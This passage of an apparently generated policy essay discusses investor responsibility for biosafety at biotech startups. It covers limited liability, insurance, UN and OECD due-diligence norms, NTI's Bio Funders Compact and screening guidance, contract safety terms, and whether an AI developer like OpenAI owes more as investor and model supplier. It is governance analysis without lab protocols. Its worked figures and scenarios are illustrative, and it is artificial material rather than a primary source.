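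Many of the victims would still go unpaid. Founders who owned 60% of the hypothetical company would owe about $6 billion, which they did not have, and the victims could not collect that amount from the lead investor instead. A venture fund with $200 million would also run out of money. Hansmann and Kraakman would then let the victims claim against the fund's own investors, so a university endowment that had supplied a tenth of the fund would owe about $110 million.

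### Objections to making shareholders pay

The main replies concerned enforcement. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) responded to Joseph Grundfest's argument that shares in dangerous companies would move to people whom American courts could not make pay. These might be foreigners whose own courts would ignore the judgment, or small shareholders not worth pursuing. Companies could also raise money by selling securities that convert into shares later, a common way to fund a startup.

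Hansmann and Kraakman answered that courts could treat such securities as shares whenever a company used them to avoid liability. They found foreign investors harder to deal with. Among other measures, they suggested requiring at least 60% of the shareholders in a risky company to be within reach of American courts, though they admitted that the figure was arbitrary. Another critic, Janet Cooper Alexander, argued that existing rules on jurisdiction would stop individual states from adopting the scheme, but she showed how Congress might do it.

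LoPucki objects that collecting from every shareholder could take thousands of lawsuits. He would instead make the people who control a company liable for its torts, whether or not they own shares. Owners anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the United States.

A 13% shareholder that did not control the invented company would owe nothing under his proposal, so the lead investor would have no more financial reason to ask for the air-handling system than it has now. It might even avoid safety decisions for fear that a court would treat its involvement as control.

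Liability could also fall on managers, which would suit people who want responsibility to stay inside the company. In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, Glynn argues for taking seriously the idea of holding top corporate officers liable for their companies' torts. Hansmann and Kraakman had doubted that this would work for very large harms. Cautious managers might overspend on safety or resign, while reckless ones might take a high salary to run a dangerous company, knowing they could never pay the damages.

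### Insurance and regulation as alternatives

Compulsory insurance could provide some of the needed safety incentive and compensation without involving shareholders. An insurer has a reason to inspect the laboratory and charge less if it is safe, and it pays the victims after an accident. If the invented company had to carry $500 million of cover, the insurer's expected loss would be $5 million. Halving the risk would reduce that loss by $2.5 million. If the premium fell by the same amount, the company would save money by buying the $1 million air-handling system.

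But suppose the company could halve the risk only by spending $10 million. Society would gain a net $40 million, but the company would still refuse, because its premium would fall by only about $2.5 million. Much larger policies may not be for sale. In 1990 an executive at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that, outside specialist markets, no corporation could buy more than $400 million to $500 million of liability cover. That limit may be out of date, but $10 billion of cover would be a very large amount for a company with $15 million.

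The law would also have to set the right minimum for each kind of laboratory. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that it would, citing taxi companies that carried exactly the insurance the law required, typically a small fraction of the cost of a serious accident. They were more hopeful about combining insurance with wider liability. In the 1970s, the American hazardous-waste industry had many small firms with very little capital. Congress then required minimum assets or insurance, and later extended liability to others, including some parent companies and customers. The industry consolidated into fewer, larger and better-funded firms. A similar change in biology might make accidents easier to pay for, but it would probably move research from startups to large drug companies.

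Millon's *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* suggests a narrower rule. Shareholders in a hazardous business would lose their limited liability if they had failed to provide reasonable compensation for victims, through insurance or cash reserves. Investors are well able to meet this requirement, since checking an insurance policy is much closer to their ordinary work than checking an air filter.

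Regulation avoids the problem of the company's small assets. An inspector who knew about the air-handling system could order the company to install it, and society would get the full benefit however little the company was worth. But the inspector has to know what to order. Hansmann and Kraakman thought detailed safety rules were easiest to write for industries with standard equipment, such as oil tankers and hotels. Writing them for a startup that invents its own methods is much harder. If an accident happens despite the rules, regulation by itself also doesn't compensate anyone.

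Insurance and regulation together could probably handle most ordinary laboratory accidents without making investors liable. They are weakest against accidents that are both new in kind and catastrophic. The C.D. Howe Institute's commentary on systemic risks, *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company’s actions*, argues that the need for new law grows as a risk becomes less reversible and harder to regulate or insure. It favours a narrow exception to limited liability for the people in control.

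In the United States, the state's role in this view is still mostly a proposal. LoPucki notes that no general law requires a company to hold minimum capital or buy liability insurance, and many privately funded experiments need no federal review. An investor that leaves safety to the company and the state is therefore often leaving it to the founders alone, and limited liability protects the founders too.

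## The view that investors must check safety before and after they invest

Aparupa Sengupta and Helia Samani of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) argue in ImpactAlpha's *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety* that biotechnology investors must check safety themselves rather than leave it to founders alone. Their argument rests on four premises: accidents and misuse in biology are foreseeable, investors have leverage over the companies they fund, early checks are cheap, and regulation leaves a gap. If all four are true, an investor that funds a laboratory without asking about safety has neglected a check it could easily have made.

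There is a regulatory gap, at least in the United States, where many privately funded experiments need no federal review. That alone does not mean investors should fill it, because an insurer or a landlord could also demand precautions. The argument depends on whether investors are unusually well placed to act.

The evidence that harm is foreseeable is more mixed. Sengupta and Samani cite a 1977 influenza outbreak that may have begun with an escape from a Soviet laboratory, and the mishandling of live anthrax at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014. Both were government laboratories. Sengupta and Samani also cite private companies that kept pathogens without permits or basic precautions at a site in Reedley, California, but they don't name a venture fund that backed the companies. These cases show that laboratories have serious accidents, but they don't establish how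 often startups have them. The risk also varies widely, since a startup that brews food flavourings in yeast is far less dangerous than one that grows influenza. A duty to ask every startup about its work is therefore easier to defend than a duty to inspect them all.

An investor probably has the most leverage before it invests. In *How We Think About Ethics in Bioindustrial Investing*, Luciani and Kan explain the approach of Juniper, a fund that backs companies using biology to make materials, chemicals and ingredients. Juniper is often a company's first institutional investor, and Luciani and Kan observe that early decisions about containment tend to last. After the deal closes, the investor's remaining leverage depends on its contract and board rights.

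### Whether self-interest is enough

Investors can ask about safety at little expense, but acting on the answers may be expensive. Sengupta and Samani argue that safety is still in investors' financial interest because a scandal affects everyone connected with the funding. They cite EcoHealth Alliance, a research non-profit that lost funding and faced several investigations although nothing conclusively tied its projects to the origin of COVID-19.

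An investor's own risk calculation gives this reply only limited support. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) want due diligence to help govern AI alongside regulation. They value a risky investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the return may vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. They caution that E(X) doesn't automatically include harm to outsiders.

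Under limited liability, the 13% shareholder from the previous section would expect to save only $9,750 by paying $130,000 towards the air-handling system. The system would also reduce the standard deviation due to the accident by about $56,000. Even with that benefit, the system is worth buying only if λ is above about 2.1, which means that the shareholder minds a dollar of standard deviation more than a certain loss of about $2.10. A venture fund that depends on a few volatile successes is unlikely to be that cautious.

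So self-interested investors would ask some questions and perhaps hire a consultant, but they would often not pay for expensive precautions. Anyone who thinks investors should insist on such precautions needs a reason that does not depend on the investors' returns.

### The UN Guiding Principles and minority investors

One reason for this view comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights even where national law requires less. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) quotes the main passages and applies them to venture capital.

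The Principles distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. In the earlier example of the startup whose expired filter made three people ill, the startup caused the harm. A fund that had pressed the founders to delay replacing the filter would have contributed to it. A fund that only held shares would have been directly linked to it through a business relationship.

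A company that causes or contributes to harm must stop doing so and help to repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm must use its leverage to reduce it, and seek more if it has too little. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how severe the harm is and what would happen if it left. The effects of leaving matter in biology because a startup that suddenly loses its backer may still have pathogens in its freezers and no money to pay the staff who look after them.

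Some investors disputed that these responsibilities applied to small shareholdings. BSR's *What the OECD Guidelines Mean for Investors* recounts that in 2013 campaigners brought complaints over a minority stake against APG, a Dutch pension fund, and Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth. The campaigners relied on guidelines for multinational companies from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Norges Bank Investment Management argued that the guidelines did not apply to minority shareholders, according to IPE, a publication for pension investors.

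International bodies have since rejected that argument. The UN human rights office stated that buying and holding shares creates a business relationship under the Guiding Principles (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nominee shareholdings*). John Ruggie, after whom the Principles are informally named, said the same about institutional investors in Brooksbank's *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors* (2015). Amnesty also quotes the OECD's *Responsible business conduct for institutional investors* (2017), according to which leverage affects what an investor can do about harm, but not whether it should carry out due diligence.

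A lead investor with 12.5% of a startup would therefore usually be linked to the startup's accidents, and would be responsible for checking its safety before investing and for as long as it held the shares. If the investor took significant managerial control, the OECD would consider that it might be contributing to the harm and might have to help remedy it. This gives an investor some reason to stay out of management, but it would still have to check safety if it did.

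The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) explicitly counts venture funds among the investors that the Principles cover. The Working Group distinguishes financial materiality (how an issue affects the investor's returns) from impact materiality (how the investment affects people and the planet), and favours considering both. In the example of the air-handling system, the shareholder's small saving is the financial side and the far larger benefit to society is the impact.

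The Working Group also reports that some investors think human rights conflict with their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in their clients' interests. It considers this a misreading, partly because harm to people often becomes a financial risk too. That argument is weaker for catastrophic accidents, because limited liability shields investors from most of the losses.

The OECD guidelines are voluntary for companies, although IPE notes that nearly 50 governments have made a binding commitment to implement them. The OECD has since issued voluntary guidance that applies the same kind of due diligence to artificial intelligence, and the law firm Freshfields lists investors among the businesses the guidance addresses. A fund that backs a startup combining AI and biology therefore has two sets of international expectations to meet, but neither specifies what the fund should ask about a virus.

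### The Bio Funders Compact

NTI has tried to supply the detail specific to biology. In June 2024 it launched the International Bio Funders Compact with CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccine development. The compact lists five commitments and gives examples of how a funder might carry them out.

Signatories promise to review biosafety and biosecurity before they fund research. In NTI's examples, qualified staff assess work that involves or might create highly transmissible and virulent agents, and weigh it against safer methods and against not funding it. Funders ordinarily do due diligence to judge whether a project will succeed. With this review, they may also reject a project that would succeed, on safety or security grounds.

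The second promise is to assess researchers' practices after funding them. A funder might inspect the laboratory, audit its written procedures or review its research plans as they change. For a startup, these checks may matter more than the initial review, because young companies often abandon their original idea.

Each signatory also promises to develop an implementation plan suited to its own mission and needs. This flexibility lets a small foundation and a large investor sign the same document, but there is no minimum standard, so a signatory could keep the promise with a fairly weak plan.

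The fourth commitment is to put a particular person or team in charge of the reviews. This makes it someone's job to raise awkward questions about a filter, which a venture partner who is keen to close a deal has little reason to do.

Finally, signatories promise to share what they learn about assessing and reducing risks. NTI suggests this could include records of research they declined to fund, which might stop a dangerous proposal from moving to the next funder. Venture funds compete for deals and keep them confidential, so they would probably find this harder than foundations would.

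In August 2026, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* listed CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio as its three signatories. The list included no AI developers, such as OpenAI, and no well-known venture capital firms. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) describes Sentinel Bio as a philanthropic fund. It is unclear whether the Global Health Security Fund takes shares in companies as a venture fund does.

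The list of signatories had not grown in two years, although NTI calls them a growing coalition. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* names the same three as the inaugural signatories. NTI also runs a forum where funders compare methods, which may reach organizations that have not signed.

### NTI's three-step screen

NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) gives funders a procedure for the first commitment.

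A hypothetical startup of ten people wants $4 million to develop an antibody against bird flu. It plans to make candidate antibodies in cultured cells and measure how tightly they bind to a single viral protein. Later it would pay an outside laboratory to test the best ones against live virus. The founders also want that laboratory to grow the virus with the antibody to see whether resistant forms emerge.

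The first step is a rapid screen. The funder asks whether the work takes place entirely on a computer, which this does not. It then asks whether the proposal involves any of the following:

- a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
- changes to a biological agent that could enable it to do large-scale harm
- an agent whose ability to spread widely or cause severe harm is unknown

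If the startup only measured binding to a protein, the answers would be no, and the investor could go on to its ordinary checks. The live virus changes the answer, because NTI lists influenza as an example of a pandemic pathogen. The resistance experiment probably meets the second criterion as well, since it could produce a virus that a treatment no longer stops. *Risky Business*, NTI's guide to the procedure, says that this step takes minutes.

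The second step is a detailed assessment. The investor gauges how bad an accident could be by asking whether people have immunity to the virus and whether the work might make it spread more easily or resist treatment. It gauges how likely an accident is by asking whether the work involves large volumes, infected animals, untested techniques or procedures that put virus into the air, and by asking about the facility's containment level, safety staff and record. A new startup has no record, so the investor would have to rely on the outside laboratory's.

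NTI says that research that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if it meets four requirements. Among them, the researchers must be able to work safely, must have minimized the remaining risk, and must show that no safer research would achieve the same public health goal. The resistance experiment seems to fail the last of these, because the startup could learn much of what it wants by altering the viral protein alone and measuring which changes weaken the binding, without growing any virus.

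The remaining requirement is substantial public health benefit in the near term, with a plausible plan to distribute it fairly around the world. Very few seed-stage drug companies could promise that, because their first clinical trial may be years away. NTI wrote the guidance for research proposals, and this requirement suits philanthropic grants much better than share purchases. An investor would have to relax it or turn down most early work on pandemic drugs.

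The third step is to check precautions. The investor confirms that the outside laboratory meets recognized standards, that a qualified biosafety officer has reviewed the plans, and that there is money and staff for safety. It also asks for a biosecurity plan, which covers things like staff screening, locked storage and tracking of dangerous materials, and for a way to review sensitive results before publication. The founders must also agree to pause work and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. If they have no such plan, NTI wants the funder to require one before the work proceeds.

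On this assessment, a fund could lead the round if the founders dropped the resistance experiment and used a suitable outside laboratory. But if an AI model designed the antibodies, the guidance would not cover that design work, because it excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products. NTI says a separate framework for such work is forthcoming. Red Queen Bio's AI models propose antibodies that its laboratory then makes, so the current guidance apparently would not cover the core of its business.

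### Reserving 1% for biosecurity

In an earlier and simpler proposal, NTI's *Instituting Biosecurity Investment* (2018), Douglas Friedman proposed that investors earmark 1% of early-stage funding in biotechnology companies for biosecurity. A company that raised $250,000 would set aside $2,500, enough for a rough plan and a few hours with a consultant. With $2.5 million, it would have $25,000 to turn the plan into policies. A round of $20 million to $50 million would provide $200,000 to $500,000, which could pay for a dedicated staff member. Beyond $100 million, Friedman expected companies to choose their own percentage.

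He preferred a percentage to a fixed sum because the cost of biosecurity grows roughly with the company, but he admitted that the right percentage was hard to determine. His figure would have produced almost $5 million from the roughly $480 million invested in 38 early-stage synthetic biology deals in 2017, and $150,000 from Red Queen Bio's seed round.

The proposal gives founders a budget they don't have to defend against other uses, and requires very little expertise from the investor. But risk is only loosely related to funding. A startup with $2.5 million might work with a dangerous virus, while one with $50 million might make detergent enzymes. Setting aside a percentage also doesn't stop an experiment that nobody should do.

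Friedman was unsure whether the idea could work widely, and he suggested a pilot with a few leading investors. NTI then planned a working group of investors and technology leaders for 2019. Investors do not seem to have generally adopted the norm he hoped for, since Sengupta and Samani later wrote only that some were beginning to ask about containment and incidents.

### Safety terms in an investment contract

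NTI's examples for the Compact include clauses for funding agreements. Grant recipients would report accidents and near misses, disclose changes of plan that bring new risks, and accept inspections. The funder could suspend or end its support after a major violation. An investor could adapt these clauses to a share purchase. For the antibody startup, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Example | If the founders do not comply |
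|---|---|---|
| Questions before investment | Which live agents will the company or its contractors handle, and who can stop an experiment? | The investor declines |
| Conditions of closing | A qualified biosafety officer approves the plans, and the company agrees to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | The investor keeps its money until they do |
| Reporting | The founders report accidents and near misses within two days, and report a new pathogen before work on it starts | The investor demands an explanation and can claim breach of contract |
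| Staged payments | The investors pay $2.5 million at closing and $1.5 million once an independent expert has approved the outside laboratory | The investors withhold the second payment |
| Right to audit | A specialist may visit every year and after any serious incident | The investor treats a refusal as a breach |

The federal screening policy leaves a gap for privately funded laboratories. The short contract clause on DNA suppliers would close that gap for one company at almost no cost.

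An investor that wants to stage its payments needs to hold some money back from the start, because it usually cannot recover what it has already paid for its shares. A grant-maker that pays every quarter can stop paying. But if the investor withheld the remaining money after any accident, the founders would have a strong reason to hide accidents. It would be better to make the payment depend on whether the safety system exists, and to penalize only concealment and recklessness. A right to audit also helps, because founders who expect an audit have less to gain from hiding accidents.

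The outside laboratory is another weak point. The startup can only promise what it controls, so the investor should require it to put the same reporting and inspection terms into its contract with the laboratory. Otherwise neither the investor nor the startup could inspect the most dangerous part of the work, which the laboratory does.

### Surveys of what investors do

The available surveys suggest that few large venture firms make comparable checks for human rights. For its 2021 report, Amnesty examined the 50 venture capital firms that had raised the most money over five years, along with three startup accelerators. Its researchers searched each firm's website for a human-rights policy, then wrote to its general counsel and followed up two weeks later. Six of the 53 replied.

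Amnesty found no evidence of human-rights due diligence at 44 firms, or 83%. Eight others said they did some human-rights or broader environmental and social checks, or were developing policies for them, but gave too little detail for Amnesty to judge them. Only Atomico, a European venture firm, potentially met the standard of the Guiding Principles. It told Amnesty it had turned down investments on such grounds, but Amnesty criticized it for not publicly reporting the risks it found.

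These results are better evidence of what firms disclose than of what they do. Amnesty acknowledged that some firms might have unpublished policies and that its sample of very large firms did not represent the industry's 2,900 or more. It still concluded that every firm without evidence of adequate checks was failing in its responsibility. That follows only if the responsibility includes disclosing those checks publicly, which Amnesty believes it does. Published policies can also overstate what a firm does. The accelerator 500 Startups reported that it considered data privacy, but its screening questionnaire did not cover the subject.

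Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) reports a second survey, by Amnesty's American branch and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, of the ten largest venture funds that had invested in generative AI and the two most active accelerators. Three of the 12 mentioned a public commitment to considering responsible technology. Only one said it carried out human-rights due diligence when deciding whether to invest, and only one was helping its portfolio companies with responsible technology.

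The Resource Centre then put similar questions to four investors in generative AI, namely Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach* reports that they were given three weeks and none replied. Their silence doesn't prove that they make no checks, but none of the three technology companies' published policies on responsible AI clearly explained how human-rights checks applied to investments.

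There seems to be no comparable survey of biosecurity checks by venture funds. NTI says that most funders do not conduct rigorous biosecurity reviews. This is plausible given the results on human rights, but NTI gives no count.

### Unenforced pledges, missing expertise and rival funds

Critics of voluntary commitments would say that investors can sign the Compact and change nothing. They have some support, because the Compact contains no penalty for signatories that neglect their promises. Contract terms are stronger because the investor can enforce them in court, but it may choose not to. A fund that learns of an accident shortly before the startup's next round has a financial reason to keep quiet, and a courier injured in that accident cannot enforce a contract between the fund and the founders.

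The institutions that supply a fund's money could apply some pressure by asking for reports on its checks, but so far they may not be asking for much. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Silicon Shadows* cites another Amnesty report, *Failing Grade*, on how university investment offices often invest in venture funds without conducting human-rights due diligence.

NTI advertises its guidance as usable by people who are not biosecurity experts, but the guidance includes a warning that it does not replace specialized expertise. Both statements are reasonable for different steps of a safety check. Almost anyone can ask whether a startup will handle live influenza, but judging whether an unknown virus uses the same receptors as known human pathogens takes a virologist. Investors already pay specialists to examine a startup's data, and they could hire others to examine its containment. Luciani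 and Kan say that Juniper seeks outside expertise when it can't answer questions raised by its framework.

Investors can also avoid some technical judgements by ruling out the worst cases in advance, as Juniper's framework does, instead of weighing their risks against their benefits. The fund refuses any company whose work aims to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or would foreseeably do so, and any DNA-synthesis company that does not follow recognized screening standards. For everything else, it relies on conversations with founders, in which no single answer is an automatic failure. Its published commitments cover the decision to invest and do not include inspections afterwards.

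Competition between funds is a harder problem, because founders with several offers can refuse a demanding investor, and those with poor safety practices have the most reason to do so. Friedman answered that investors already impose many conditions, and that nearly all of them require a cybersecurity plan. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. A cyberattack puts the investor's money at risk because it mostly hurts the company and its customers, while much of the harm from an escaped pathogen would fall on strangers.

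A shared standard would reduce the disadvantage to investors who ask about safety, because founders could not avoid the questions by changing investors. Three signatories are far too few for that. In the meantime, a demanding lead investor can still affect a whole round, since the smaller investors mostly accept its terms. It can also change the behaviour of founders who have never thought about biosecurity. Friedman suggests there are many of them, because scientific training concentrates on biosafety. These founders would have little reason to turn down a $4 million offer over a few questions and an annual visit.

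## Whether an AI developer that invests owes more than other investors

Either a venture fund or OpenAI could lead a startup's seed round, ask the founders the same questions about biosafety and receive the same 12.5% of the shares. But OpenAI is also a frontier AI developer, meaning it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the startup may use those models in its research. Some people think a developer therefore owes more than a fund. Others think a developer that pays for biological defences is already doing more for safety than its rivals, and that critics should encourage it.

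### Defence as a safety measure

Jason Kwon defended the investment in Red Queen Bio as a way to reduce risk. He told Seetharaman that OpenAI wanted to make the whole ecosystem more resilient and that "more technology" was one of the best ways to do it. He added that OpenAI would consider backing other startups working on similar problems.

This argument is most convincing if dangerous knowledge will spread whatever one company does. A developer can train its own model to refuse to help with a bioweapon, but an attacker may later get similar help from a model with weaker safeguards. In that case the refusals mainly delay the attacker, and somebody has to use the delay to prepare drugs, vaccines and early-warning systems. OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, describes the aim as building defences with trusted partners before less responsible actors can use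 similar capabilities for harm.

Rajaniemi's idea of "defensive co-scaling" is a more specific version of the argument. In the launch announcement, he wrote that traditional biodefence deals with fairly static threats on flat budgets, whereas AI could multiply the threats as fast as the industry adds computing power. Red Queen Bio therefore builds its defences on the leading AI models, so the defences should improve whenever the models do.

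Rajaniemi did not expect governments to increase biodefence budgets exponentially, but he thought they could create incentives for private spending, and he wanted to borrow ideas from catastrophe insurance. He also predicted that the investors behind the AI boom would not tolerate an unpriced risk on the scale of COVID. Limited liability makes this prediction doubtful, because it leaves other people to bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. But an investor with money in every part of the economy would lose a lot if a pandemic shut it down.

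Rajaniemi named Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as an inspiration. Buterin advocates defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc", which means speeding up progress on technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. He prefers defences that don't depend on a central authority. Indoor air filters fit the idea well because they work against many diseases and can't be used to start an epidemic.

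Rajaniemi disagrees with Buterin on two points. He doubts that anyone can build purely defensive capabilities first, because he thinks these depend on general capabilities. He also doubts that decentralization alone can keep defenders ahead of attackers, a view he reached partly while writing *Darkome*, his novel about near-future biotechnology.

Both disagreements make safety checks more important. A company that sells air filters needs little biosecurity oversight, but one that uses general AI models and an automated laboratory to prepare for future viruses has tools that could be used for other purposes. If Rajaniemi is right that defence needs such tools, a defensive startup needs as much oversight as any other company that has them. And if decentralization is not enough, the public has to rely more on a few companies behaving well.

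A startup with a good purpose still needs precautions. Suppose its drugs reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophic outbreak by 0.1 percentage points, while the risk of an accident in its own laboratory adds 0.01 points. The world is safer with the startup than without it, which is a good reason to fund it. But if a better air-handling system would halve the laboratory risk, installing it would make the world safer still.

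### Blame for getting involved

The forum commenter who thought critics were punishing Red Queen Bio's founders for trying to help called this attitude "Copenhagen ethics". The name comes from the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum physics, in which observing a particle affects it. In the ethical version, anyone who engages with a problem becomes responsible for it, while people who ignore it escape blame.

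The complaint applies to investors as well as founders. If OpenAI had invested the money in an office software company, nobody would have asked it about machines that could produce viruses. A developer that sees this may decide biodefence is too much trouble.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI became responsible for biological risk only when it invested. It is less effective against critics who think OpenAI was already responsible because its models might help an attacker. They can consistently expect a developer that invests in defence to be careful, while criticizing one that spends nothing on defence more harshly.

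Whether a duty deters AI developers from investing also depends on how much it requires. Few would abandon a $15 million investment because they had to ask about containment and publish a short account of the answers, but many might if they had to guarantee that the startup would never have an accident.

### Investor, supplier, research partner and source of risk

The case for a heavier duty begins with OpenAI's roles beyond investing, which a venture fund usually doesn't have. Besides leading Red Queen Bio's seed round, OpenAI ran a joint study with the company and supplied GPT-5 for the study. It also develops models that could increase the danger Red Queen Bio exists to reduce.

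OpenAI largely accepts that its models can be a source of risk. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company recalls that ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model it treated as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework. That label triggers stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the model to cause harm.

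A developer that also supplies its model to the startup could owe more after an accident. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a fund with a small stake would normally be linked to harm that a startup caused, but would not be considered to have contributed to it. If the developer's model suggested a quicker way to process samples, and the startup released a virus into the air by using that method, the developer would find it much harder to deny that it had contributed.

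An AI developer can supply a model to a company or run a joint study with it without owning any of its shares. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes an automated laboratory that OpenAI ran with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. With GPT-5 directing the work, the laboratory cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40%, although people still prepared the samples. OpenAI's responsibility for the instructions GPT-5 gave would be much the same whether or not it owned part of Ginkgo.

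An AI developer that invests in a startup owes more than other investors mainly because of what it supplies and does. Owning shares adds to this duty by giving the developer more information and influence. If OpenAI bought 12.5% of a company that brewed food flavourings and never used OpenAI's models, it would owe roughly what any other investor owed.

It is also unclear how much Red Queen Bio depends on OpenAI. Rajaniemi wrote that the company worked with "frontier labs" and built on the leading models in general, so OpenAI may be only one of several suppliers. In that case, each would be responsible for what its own models contributed.

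Having several roles can also make a developer a worse supervisor, because the roles that give it more reason to check a startup's safety also give it reasons to overlook what it finds. A supplier with no shares in a careless startup can cut it off and lose only a customer. If the supplier is also an investor, cutting off the startup reduces the value of its own stake, and if it is a research partner, it may lose a study that it wanted to publish.

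### What a developer can foresee

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that people who build AI systems are morally responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend them. Their subject is civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, but the principle applies more broadly. A person who throws a rock at someone's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land, because they could have foreseen it.

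Nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for an assault, but Trusilo and Danks argue that AI is different because it makes many other technologies more powerful, including weapons. They mention a 2022 experiment in which researchers at a drug company used their own AI model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours.

Developers collect information that funds do not have. In 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life-science research. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests of a later version for dangerous abilities. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. They then wrote three questions about each, in which the model had to explain why a subtle mistake had spoiled the experiment. In another, the model designed DNA sequences and did significantly worse than a free, simpler program. OpenAI rated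 the model's overall biological and chemical capability as "High" but below "Critical", its top level.

These tests measure what a model could do for any user, not whether a particular startup locks its freezer. A life-sciences fund that employs virologists may be better than an AI company at foreseeing an ordinary laboratory accident. The AI company is better at foreseeing problems with the AI itself, such as a model that gives confident but unsafe advice about a procedure.

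The foresight argument doesn't excuse ordinary funds either. Any investor can foresee that a live influenza virus might escape, and by Trusilo and Danks's standard, an investor who never thought about that risk is no less responsible.

Trusilo and Danks accept that developers can reduce or even remove their responsibility by taking precautions. Developers could compare what experts and non-experts can do with a model, mark the model so that investigators can trace it, and monitor its use and report dangerous activity. A developer that invests in a biology startup could monitor the startup's use of its model especially well, since it knows what the startup is supposed to be working on. But Trusilo and Danks think reporting will achieve little unless governments set up somewhere to send the reports.

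### What a developer gains and could lose

All investors hope to profit, so profit alone can't explain why a developer would owe more. But a developer can benefit even if the startup fails. If Red Queen Bio had failed in January 2026, OpenAI would still have had a published study in which GPT-5 improved a laboratory method.

OpenAI is open about its interest in such results. In *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, a call for applications, OpenAI says it particularly wants projects that advance biodefence and also help identify new uses for AI in the life sciences. Commercial pressure is behind this interest. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, reports that investors are asking how far AI companies can expand into new markets as the companies prepare to go public. If a developer wants an impressive result soon, it has a reason to hurry the startup that could produce it.

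A developer may also have much more to lose than a fund. Suppose it is worth $500 billion, and a serious accident at a startup it backed would reduce that value by 1%, or $5 billion. If the accident has a 1% chance, as in the earlier example, the developer's expected loss is $50 million. The $1 million air-handling system would halve the risk and so reduce that expected loss by $25 million, compared with $9,750 for the 13% shareholder.

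The 1% fall in value is an invented figure, and the true effect might be far smaller. But if it is even roughly right, a developer has a selfish reason to pay for precautions that a fund would refuse. The calculation also assumes that the public finds out about the accident. A developer that expects to lose billions over one has a strong reason to hide it, so it matters that someone else at the startup can report it.

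### Model access as a lever

A developer that supplies a startup's AI model can withdraw access at any time, even after paying for its shares in full, and can make continued access depend on safety controls. It doesn't need a board seat or a veto to do this, and it can set the same conditions for companies in which it owns no shares.

OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-Rosalind. It launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme in May 2026 to give approved developers of defensive tools free access to the model. The application form has sections on responsible use and biosecurity and on security and access controls. OpenAI's *Request access* lists the general criteria for organizations that want to use GPT-Rosalind, which must show that they have:

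- a legitimate scientific purpose with a clear public benefit
- a process for reporting misconduct
- controls against misuse by insiders
- a named person who is accountable for safety and oversight
- limits on which employees can use the model, and a way to remove their access promptly
- security systems that protect the model from intruders

OpenAI relies heavily on this vetting. According to the system card, OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse malicious requests for meaningful help making a weapon. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse after granting access, but it doesn't use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produces them. If it finds signs of misuse, it can ask the customer for information, require the customer to fix a security or governance problem, or narrow or end the customer's access.

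Suppose OpenAI had led the seed round for the ten-person antibody startup from the previous section, and the startup's biosafety officer resigned. If she was also the person accountable for safety under the access criteria, OpenAI could limit the startup to literature searches until it hired a replacement. A venture fund could do little more than complain to the founders unless it had negotiated the right to do more in advance.

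An AI developer's control over how its models are used can also close part of a gap in federal policy. A private company with no federal funding can generally do dangerous gain-of-function research without breaking the 2026 policy. But OpenAI's June action plan excludes such research, as the government defines it, from the approved uses of GPT-Rosalind. The exclusion covers designing, planning and troubleshooting the research as well as conducting it.

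OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a contract for a separate access programme covering the company's mainline models, shows how strict the terms can be. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorized access or misuse, and must have channels for staff to report misconduct. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must generally cover the cost.

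OpenAI gets extensive power over its customers and passes much of the financial risk to them. A small startup probably could not pay for a serious accident, so its promise to cover OpenAI's costs may be worth little in the worst cases. The arrangement still shows that a developer can supervise a company's use of AI without accepting responsibility for the results.

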